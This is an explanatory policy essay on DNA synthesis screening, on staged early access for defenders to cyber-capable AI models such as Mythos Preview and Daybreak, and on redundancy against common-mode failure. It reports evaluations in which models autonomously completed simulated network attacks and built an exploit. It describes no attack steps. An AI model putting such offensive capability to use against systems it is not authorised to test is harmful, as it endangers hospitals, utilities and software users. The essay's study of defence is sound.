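Suppose a university team developing a vaccine orders a gene from a dangerous virus. The supplier's software compares the order with a list of sequences of concern, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. Most orders match nothing and go ahead, but this one matches, so the supplier checks that the laboratory exists, that the customer works there, and that the laboratory's research gives a plausible reason for the purchase. Dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with their relatives, so a biologist at the supplier then examines the match and may ask the customer to explain the order. The supplier fills, delays or refuses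 the order, and reports any serious remaining concern to the authorities.

The customer check is less developed than the sequence check. Software can compare two sequences, but a person has to judge whether an unfamiliar customer's explanation is honest. A small company with no biologist to spare may find it easier to refuse the order, which hurts customers from little-known institutions.

Reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Monrad and colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the companies that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would be caught about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and filled the other 28%. An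 attacker refused by one company could try another, unless the first had already given investigators a name and address.

Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. But the public has an interest in knowing which companies fail. Regulators could publish the overall pass rate and give the names only to auditors and a legislative committee, although honest customers then could not avoid the worst suppliers.

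Screening software needs constant maintenance. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, an October 2025 study found that some AI-designed sequences exposed weaknesses in this software, and companies had reduced those weaknesses with updates before the study appeared. Somebody has to pay for such updates and make sure every supplier installs them.

### Who holds the list and who sees the orders

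Whoever writes the list of sequences of concern decides which research attracts suspicion, and anyone who sees the orders learns what laboratories are working on. That information can be worth a lot to a rival drug company or a foreign government. The main designs divide these two powers differently.

| Design | Who holds the list | Who sees the orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company's own tool | The company | The company | Quality varies and outsiders can't easily check it |
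| Shared open standard | A public-interest body, which publishes the tool | The company | Attackers can study the tool too |
| Encrypted query service | The service, which keeps the list secret | The company, but not the service | Outsiders can't see what is on the list |
| State database | A government agency | The company, and perhaps the agency | The government could monitor research |

Under America's 2024 framework, suppliers could use a commercial screening tool, an open-source one or their own, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. This avoided dependence on any one list, but different suppliers could treat the same customer differently.

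The leading open standard is the Common Mechanism. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, began developing it with the World Economic Forum, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), based in Geneva, now maintains it. Suppliers can run it on their own computers, so they need not send customers' designs to another organisation. Researchers anywhere can inspect the code and complain if it flags ordinary work as dangerous. But because the tool is public, it is poorly suited to recording hazards that scientists have decided not to publish.

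SecureDNA, a free service from a Swiss foundation, screens encrypted DNA orders for hazardous sequences. The supplier's software scrambles an order before sending it. The service compares the scrambled order with an equally scrambled list and returns any match, without learning the rest of the order or revealing the list. Because the list is secret, it can include hazards that would be unwise to publish, but customers have to trust a list they can't read. A government might press the foundation to add sequences that interest it commercially, and nobody outside would notice. This would be harder if independent biologists had the right to inspect the list and to publish the number and general type of additions.

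A state database gives the list legal force and can draw on classified information. If it also received every order, officials would have a record of the biological research that private companies and universities were planning. Officials don't need to see harmless orders for security, so a government should receive, at most, the orders that remain suspicious after review.

Relying on a single list or tool also risks common-mode failure, because an error in it would affect every company. A dozen different tools would probably not share the same error, but an attacker could then choose the supplier with the worst tool. It makes sense to require all tools to pass the same test and let companies choose among those that do.

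### The law in late 2026

The United States adopted something close to this on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a White House policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who each customer is, report suspicious orders to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

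The American design divides power over DNA screening among several bodies. NIST, a standards agency that neither sells DNA nor makes arrests, writes the screening rules, maintains the official list and the method for deciding what belongs on it, and tests suppliers with simulated attacks. Private screeners check the orders, and the FBI and other authorities receive reports of flagged ones.

Reporting, the last step, could still go wrong. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, while suppliers separately report concerns they can't resolve. If the direct reports arrive before a company's biologist has cleared the legitimate orders, the FBI will accumulate records on vaccine researchers. NIST hasn't yet standardised the timing and procedures for reporting. It could prevent this problem by having screeners wait for a short review unless the threat is urgent.

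An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and a single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties give universities a strong reason to comply, but also a reason to forbid unusual purchases that the policy allows. Banks facing large fines have been similarly overcautious with foreign charities. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Science, the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but expected it to create an enormous amount of work for institutions' biosafety officers.

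The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is easy to change because it rests on executive authority. NIST's duties under it depend on funding that may not arrive. The policy came 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. A month before it appeared, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned that suppliers were about to face a stricter standard under the old framework without the guidance the government had promised.

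Congress could regulate the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in January 2026 that would require suppliers to screen orders, verify customers and submit to audits. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. The bill also supports ways to detect suspicious patterns across orders while protecting customers' privacy. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) records that a House bill followed in August and went to committee. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills and pass the result early in its next term.

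Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole market. Responsible suppliers have reason to support it because they currently compete with companies that save money by not screening orders. Their support also creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as Hopkins (2026) notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Large companies might favour expensive audits that a new competitor couldn't afford. Free screening tools and fees that rise with a company's sales would reduce large companies' advantage.

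The European Union had no general duty to screen in force by late 2026. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act at the end of 2025, and *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), a presentation from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, reported that the Commission was considering screening requirements. In October 2026, a committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that Austria's states objected to the regulation in the package because it would shift powers from member states and regions to the Commission. Their objection was to the regulation generally, but it would also apply to a central European list of dangerous sequences.

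Britain has relied on voluntary screening guidance that it published in October 2024. A British company can therefore choose not to screen a private customer's order, though ordinary export and pathogen controls still apply.

### Suppliers and machines outside the rules

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium has long claimed that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. By 2025, according to Diggans, it had 40 members in 10 countries. The 80% figure is old and comes from the industry. It is also a share of capacity, which matters little if an attacker can find one small company that doesn't check orders. A better measure would be the share of all suppliers that stop a realistic test order. The NIST tests could eventually provide this for companies that sell to federally funded US customers.

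About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, so American rules alone would leave a large gap. Hopkins thinks foreign suppliers might adopt the same checks without a treaty in order to sell in the American market. This will work best on companies that want American customers. For the others, ChinaTalk proposes adding screening to talks between Washington and Beijing, since it is narrow, fairly easy to verify, and not much of a burden on either country. A shared test for suppliers would be a sensible start, because neither government would have to hand over its researchers' orders.

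Benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, are harder to control because no supplier sees the sequences. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the US health department, recommends that manufacturers build in sequence checks and verify their customers. The November policy goes much further and requires machines to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. It allows limited offline use on conditions that NIST must verify.

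This requirement covers only new machines, and many older ones are already in use. Manufacturers may offer to exchange these or buy them back, but the policy doesn't require it. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary for their 2030 targets, yet they know of nobody working full-time on securing them.

A machine that needs outside permission for each job also gives the screener power over its owner. Like the chips that would shut down when their authorisation lapsed, the machine could stop working because of a technical fault, an unpaid bill or a political dispute between countries. A hospital making an urgent diagnostic test might then have to wait for a foreign server. IFP thinks modern cryptography could allow secure, centralised screening even for machines kept off the internet. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered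 pathogens without a connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If an independent test confirmed this, machines could screen locally and owners would depend less on a remote authority.

### Laboratories for hire and other checkpoints

DNA screening doesn't block every route to an attack. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 quotes, points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

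Monrad and colleagues have started a programme on other physical chokepoints, beginning with contract research companies, automated laboratories, and materials such as live pathogens. A laboratory for hire could supply the hands-on skill that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly lacked. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running. Such services will help legitimate researchers, but a company that runs experiments for strangers has as much reason to check its customers as one that sells DNA. It may also be able to check them more effectively, because it sees a whole project rather than a single purchase.

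Borders offer a weaker check. *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, from Homeland Security Newswire, argues that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it. Better training would help, but unlabelled tubes of laboratory-made DNA look much alike. Suppliers can identify the DNA much more easily because they have its sequence before they make it.

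### When physical controls stop working

Controlling materials works only while the harmful use needs something unusual. In Bostrom's thought experiment about home-made nuclear weapons, the ingredients are glass, metal and a battery, so a shopkeeper could not tell from a request for them what the buyer intended. Cyberattacks are already close to this, because an attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which nearly everybody has. Fraud is somewhat easier to interrupt because the criminal has to collect the money, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment.

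Controlling an ingredient, even an unusual one, is less effective if people can make it themselves. Benchtop machines have begun to let users make DNA instead of ordering it from suppliers. Checks can then be applied to sales of the machines, and after that to sales of their supplies, which for many current models come only from the manufacturer. If a laboratory could someday make long stretches of DNA from common chemicals on equipment it had built itself, officials would have to inspect laboratories or give up the check. Inspections might be tolerable if they covered only a few hundred specialised laboratories, but extending them to every school and garage would be the general surveillance that physical controls are meant to avoid.

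How quickly a supplier or analyst must respond depends on the attack. A DNA supplier can hold an order for a week while someone checks it by phone, because the customer still has months of work ahead. An automated cyberattack may be over before an analyst opens the alert. Even in biology, a report can't help stop an attack until someone reads it, so Monrad and colleagues want better ways to pass warnings to law enforcement, alongside refusals and access controls.

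The conditions that make screening useful can also change faster than the rules. American policy calls for a review at least every four years, and NTI proposes one every two. Monrad and colleagues wrote that technical advances over the previous six months had already required changes to their screening strategy. They are still optimistic that better software and secure benchtop machines can keep up with these advances, but say they would give screening lower priority if it became less robust than they hoped.

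## Giving defenders early access to capable models

Although no supplier can stop a cyberattack by refusing an order, defenders can try to find software flaws before attackers do. Defender-first access means giving defenders a new capability before its general release, so that they can use the adaptation buffer to fix flaws that attackers would soon find with similar models.

Two companies tried early access for defenders on a large scale in 2026. Anthropic gave selected organisations an unreleased model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it now calls Daybreak.

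### How a staged release works

A staged release has five steps:

1. The developer, and ideally an outside tester, measures what the new model can do.
2. The developer chooses defenders and checks who they are, how well they protect their accounts and what they plan to test.
3. The defenders search for flaws in private, because a published flaw helps attackers until users have installed a repair.
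4. Whoever maintains the software writes a patch, and users install it. By convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner.
5. The developer releases the model to everyone, usually with safeguards against misuse.

The steps overlap in practice. Anthropic was still adding members months after the first ones began reporting flaws, and most of those flaws had no patch yet.

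### The test results behind the urgency

The first step produced an alarming result in April 2026. Until then, no model had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's new model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, as AISI reported a month later in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

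Other developers caught up quickly. Less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed, and Moonshot then published the model's weights.

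Ten attempts are too few to rank models whose scores differ by one or two. The testers also gave each model initial access to the network, which had no active defenders, and didn't penalize the models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and small utilities probably aren't well defended.

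### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. The company gave access to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and set the price for participants at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners, who withheld most details to protect users.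 The update does not give a total for the flaws the partners fixed.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries. They included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

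Anthropic later moved towards giving defenders the model's results instead of the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic began working with security companies in August to add Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to products that hospitals, utilities and banks already use. Their staff receive a suggested patch or an alert and never instruct the model directly. Many more people can therefore benefit without each getting a tool they could use for attacks, though they can only ask for what the product's designers allow.

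In October, Anthropic (2026) began sending engineers to operators of critical infrastructure and offering free scans to open-source projects. It admitted that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### OpenAI's applicants and partners

OpenAI started from a different principle. In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, the company said it did not think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anyone who does security work can therefore apply for access, although OpenAI still decides whom to admit.

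OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers. Members of Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals when they use certain general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code or analysing malware, but OpenAI's newest general models keep their standard safeguards. Daybreak Red adds specialised hacking models for authorised attacks on systems that the member owns or has permission to test. Individuals can apply only for Blue and need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Red is for organisations, and the strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

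OpenAI also reaches defenders through other companies. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 10 August 2026) names 16 partners, including the consultancies Accenture and KPMG and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The partners use the models on behalf of their customers, who never get direct access. For open-source software, OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects, including the programming language Python, had signed up by June.

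There is little evidence of what all this has achieved. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's engineers used one specialised model to find two serious flaws in the Chrome browser, which Google patched, and that OpenAI found three critical flaws in a popular database. But neither OpenAI's guide to Daybreak nor its August announcement includes the number of members, the value of any credits, or the total number of flaws found and repaired. Outsiders can at least check some of Anthropic's claims.

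### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

The best data on repair concern open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scans such projects itself and publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists the May totals, and Anthropic (2026) updated its dashboard in November.

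| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers patched about 23 a week between the two dates. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, since maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it or decide that one isn't worth fixing.

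Most of the delay comes from human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic pays six outside firms to do this, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. A maintainer then has to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for the more serious flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. A flaw counts as "patched" once the project has published a fix, but a hospital may take months to install it.

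Companies repair their own code much faster than projects that rely on volunteers. In three weeks in May, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws using a model that was already public. Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Their flaws may also have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that a stronger model is of limited use to a project with nobody free to review its output.

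Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, though the company's dashboard showed 629 for the same date. The reason for the difference is unclear. He also found more than 1,600 duplicates, which suggests that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are still pending.

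The lower figure comes from the ledger, which covers Anthropic's own scanning of open-source projects and leaves out most of what partners fixed in their own software. Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws in one version of Firefox. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was therefore wrong to present the figure as the result of the whole project.

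Garrity's figures for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are more damaging. Its maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's free scanning service. They rejected 19 and accepted 6, all of low severity. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they checked, but the scanning service leaves that checking to the maintainers. One project is a small sample, and curl's code is unusually well tested. Still, a volunteer can spend an afternoon checking a report that Anthropic produced at almost no cost.

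Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits Anthropic with finding. He sees this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But we would also expect few of the flaws to be exploited if defenders found them first, so the figure can't show how much harm the model would have done if attackers had had it.

Disclosure deadlines could make the backlog more dangerous. Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Given the two-week average, a maintainer with one report could probably meet that deadline, but a maintainer with 20 could not, and attackers might get the details before users had a patch.

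Anthropic holds about 33,000 possible flaws that it hasn't reported to anyone, most of them unchecked. The list would be very useful to a thief or an intelligence agency. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each flaw it has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the details. But nobody outside the company can check who has seen the list.

### What happened when bug-finding tools were open to all

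Fuzzers are the strongest precedent for giving everyone the same tools. They feed a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and record which ones make it crash. Kapoor and Narayanan cite freely available bug-finding tools, including fuzzers, as a success for defenders, and note in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the security industry paid for much of the work. Google's OSS-Fuzz, for example, has tested important open-source projects continuously since 2016, according to the Atlantic Council. Confining fuzzers to 50 large companies would have kept them from many of the small projects that later relied on them.

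The comparison with fuzzers has three weaknesses. First, a fuzzer produces a crash, which a skilled person must still turn into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can also build the attack. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and built an attack that would let a criminal pass off a fake website as a bank's.

AI models also find flaws that fuzzers miss. ITPro mentions one that automated testing tools had reached five million times without detecting. Software that defenders have fuzzed for years may therefore still contain many old flaws that a new model could expose all at once.

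The third weakness is speed. Defenders had years to learn to use fuzzers, but AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded that trend.

Fuzzers are therefore a better guide to where AI bug-finding may lead eventually than to the next year or two. In the long run, a developer who checks code with a strong model before publishing it has an advantage over any attacker. Anthropic expects this too, but warns that the dangerous period is now, while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk during the transition. They call Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants "important but insufficient on their own".

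The precedent doesn't rule out a head start for defenders, but it does suggest keeping the head start short.

### Who gets in and who gains

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Glasswing. It expanded the program in June after working with existing partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, among others. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Favoring organizations with such wide reach is a sensible way to allocate scarce places, because a patch to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But no single hospital or town water company could meet that standard. They have to wait for suppliers to patch their software, and nobody looks for flaws in their own old equipment and unusual settings.

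Most countries also had no member in the June group, though many of its members supply infrastructure abroad. BT became the first British company to join publicly, two months after the launch (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about 0.2% of that number.

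Members also gain commercially. A bank that gets early access can repair its systems before its competitors do. A security company gains more, because it can sell a service that companies outside the programme can't match. OpenAI's partners have this advantage, since their customers can't use the restricted models themselves. A small security firm in Kenya or Peru might do excellent work and still lose clients to one of the 16 companies on OpenAI's list. OpenAI warns would-be partners that expressing interest doesn't guarantee a place, and its guide to Daybreak doesn't describe any way to appeal a refusal.

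The AI companies benefit from giving their help as credits. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for Glasswing and another $35 million in August for organisations that help open-source maintainers. It had also given $4 million in direct donations. Credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and security teams that use them learn to depend on its models. Credits can pay for scanning and drafting patches, which AI has already made cheap, but not for a volunteer to take a week off work to review the drafts. TNW (2026) noted that European maintainers also faced new duties to report flaws from 11 September, three weeks after the fund's launch.

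Members of these programmes may also not be free to share everything they learn. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Anthropic didn't allow Glasswing partners to share findings more broadly, including with regulators and maintainers, until some weeks into the project. Confidentiality protects users until a flaw is fixed, but a private company shouldn't be able to decide whether a regulator hears about a weakness in a power grid. Members can also lose the model altogether, as happened in June when a US government directive suspended access to Anthropic's newest models.

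Neither programme has set a date for ending exclusive access. In June, Anthropic said it would release Mythos-level capabilities generally once it had strong enough safeguards, and that no company yet had them. It then made Claude Fable 5 generally available, but the model blocks security work that could serve either attack or defence. Ordinary users therefore got a more capable model without the ability that made early access valuable. OpenAI still reserves its specialised models for Daybreak Red.

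These restrictions make less sense as open-weight models catch up. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which doesn't make it equal to Mythos Preview. But once an open-weight model does match Mythos Preview, criminals can download it, while a law-abiding security team may still be waiting for approval.

### Models that stay inside the company

With a staged release, the public at least learns that a new capability exists. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is concerned about companies using their best models internally for a long time without releasing them. Society then has less warning of what is coming, because the public and most officials judge AI by the models they can use.

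Suppose an open-weight model will match a new capability ten months after a company first develops it. If the company announces the capability immediately, defenders have ten months to prepare. If it first uses the model privately for six months, they have only four, because the open-weight model still arrives on the same date.

Mythos Preview shows how far public knowledge of AI capabilities can lag. Its completion rate on AISI's test rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 between two versions with the same name, and the public learned of the change only because AISI had access to the newer one. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. Developers could reduce this lag by giving a public tester access to their strongest internal model and letting it publish simple results, such as completion rates, even if nobody else outside the company ever uses the model.

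Defender-first access could widen this gap if it became an excuse for keeping models private indefinitely. The company would keep using its best model for its own work, and it alone would decide when the world was ready for the public to have it.

### Other ways to decide who gets access

Letting the company choose who gets early access is the fastest method, which matters when defenders' head start may last only months. Anthropic knew what its model could do and could approach the makers of the most important software immediately. This method would be hard to defend after the first few weeks, because the company is choosing among its own customers, suppliers and potential competitors.

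Published eligibility rules would limit that discretion. For example, a developer could promise to give access to any hospital, utility or maintainer of widely used software that passed a security check, to explain each refusal, and to allow an independent appeal. OpenAI has published the factors it considers, but one of them, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, could justify almost any decision. However, an attacker can set up a company that meets more precise rules, and such rules also favour organisations with staff to complete the application.

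An independent body could allocate early-access places and money instead. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the flood of reports. Two open-source security organisations, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the fund. They have no model to sell and know which projects are overwhelmed, though they may hesitate to offend the companies that fund them. Organisations like these seem best placed to distribute credits and, more importantly, to pay for reviewers.

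Public bodies could reach defenders who would never apply for early access. A national cybersecurity agency could run a restricted model for every small hospital and water company in the country, then help them with repairs, though lasting support would be a larger task. But some governments would rather exploit a flaw than fix it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency. A law could require the cybersecurity agency to report every flaw it finds to the software's maintainers by a fixed deadline, and give an independent inspector access to its records.

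A fixed date for general release limits how long early access stays exclusive, whoever chooses the members, and stops early members from keeping their advantage by default. But the date may turn out to be too early if safeguards fail or most of the patches are late. A developer could set the date six months ahead and allow itself one extension, provided it publishes its reasons and an outside tester has checked them. The restriction could also end early if an open-weight model matched the restricted one on that tester's attack simulations, because denying defenders access would then no longer keep the capability from attackers.

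## Building redundancy and local capacity

Early access helps defenders remove flaws, but some attacks will still succeed. Redundancy means having more than one way to provide a service, so that a hospital, for example, can keep treating patients when one of them fails. It rarely requires anyone to watch the public or approve what people do.

### What redundancy requires

If ransomware locks a hospital's records, the hospital needs spare capacity, such as beds and staff at a neighbouring hospital that can take its ambulances. It also needs an offline backup, because ransomware encrypts every copy it can reach over the network, and an independent supplier for essential services, so that one company's failure doesn't stop them all. Staff need to know how to order tests and record doses on paper, and the nurse in charge needs to be able to switch to paper without waiting for head office, whose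 email may also be down.

Many organisations have planned these arrangements but never tried them. A backup may turn out to be incomplete the first time someone restores it, and a nurse who trained after the hospital dropped paper charts may never have used one. A hospital can check for these problems by running one ward without computers for a shift and timing how long it takes to restore a real set of records.

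In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that infrastructure operators should keep the ability to run without AI, using manual or older methods, even though this costs money and is less efficient. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little slack. Jackson is mainly concerned with AI systems that misbehave on their own, but a fallback is just as useful when an attacker disables the main system.

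Fallbacks get harder to keep as AI spreads. If a power company redesigns its control room around AI and lets its experienced operators go, it can't quickly return to manual control. Spare capacity also looks wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong. Jackson argues that companies and countries that lose less to AI incidents may eventually overtake those that adopted AI first. That gives a business a reason to protect itself, but not to spend more for the benefit of its customers and neighbours.

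### Why another backup may add almost nothing

Backups protect a service only if they don't all fail together. Engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides each system's failures into a share b that comes from a cause affecting every system at once, and a remainder that happens independently. If each of n systems fails with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is about:

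bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

The chance that a service fails completely is the chance of a common-mode failure, in which a shared cause disables every system, plus the chance that every system fails separately. If three systems each have a 10% chance of failing and no shared cause of failure, the chance of complete failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. If a fifth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, the chance is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 0.0205. The service is then about 20 times as likely to fail completely, although it has the same number of backups.

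| Number of systems | No shared cause (b = 0) | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

With b at 0.2, going from three systems to five reduces the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points, because the risk cannot fall below bp. Two systems with little in common (1.4%) are safer than five that share a lot (2.0%). An organisation that already has a backup should usually look for what its two systems share before it buys a third.

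The right value of b is hard to know. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes an industrial checklist that gives values of 1% to 10% for sensors, and an older one that gives 30% in the worst case. Critics find the industrial checklist's scores somewhat arbitrary. The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every system, which may overstate the danger.

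The usual values are probably too low for deliberate attacks. They describe equipment that breaks down, whereas an attacker can search for a single flaw that gives access to all three systems, and AI models make that search easier.

Suppose a city buys emergency call handling from three companies so that it always has two in reserve, and the companies have no duty to say whose AI models they use. If all three use the same model to sort calls, an outage or an input that fools the model could stop them all at once. Officials might not know that the city had much less protection than they intended.

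### The CrowdStrike failure and two outages in 2025

The best-known recent common-mode failure was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on customers' Windows computers. The update caused the software to try to read a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

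Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was so large because airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services had each made a reasonable decision to buy good security software, and had chosen the same product. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Airlines could fall back on paper boarding passes, but not on backup computers that ran the same software.

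CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of its program, but not this kind of update, which went to everyone at once. It later began sending such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive. Staging reduces the number of computers that fail together, and it doesn't require anyone to change supplier. But when an update defends against a real attack, staging leaves the last group to receive it unprotected for longer, so the stages may have to take hours rather than weeks.

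Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025 because of a fault in its redundancy. According to Amazon, three copies of a program in separate locations updated the address directory for an important database service in northern Virginia. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left no addresses. Errors in the database service lasted almost three hours, and some other services took about 14 hours to recover fully. The three copies protected the directory against the loss of a location, but they all followed the same flawed procedure.

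A month later, an oversized file disrupted Cloudflare for about three hours. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and both ChatGPT and Claude became hard to reach. Someone who paid for both so that one could serve as a backup could have lost both at once, even though rival companies had built the models and neither model had failed.

### Finding what separate systems share

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the shared feature that lets one cause affect several systems. Their examples of coupling factors include the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. In the CrowdStrike case, the root cause was a bad file and the coupling factor was the same software on every machine. Someone buying AI services should add the underlying model, the cloud region, the login service and the country whose laws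 bind the supplier to the list of coupling factors. When a US directive suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a second American supplier would have been a poor safeguard against another directive.

Buyers can't check for these links unless suppliers disclose them. A hospital could require each supplier to name the models and cloud services it depends on and to give notice when they change. A regulator could add up the answers and warn if, say, 70% of a region's hospitals relied on one cloud location. The full list would help an attacker, so the regulator should probably publish only the totals.

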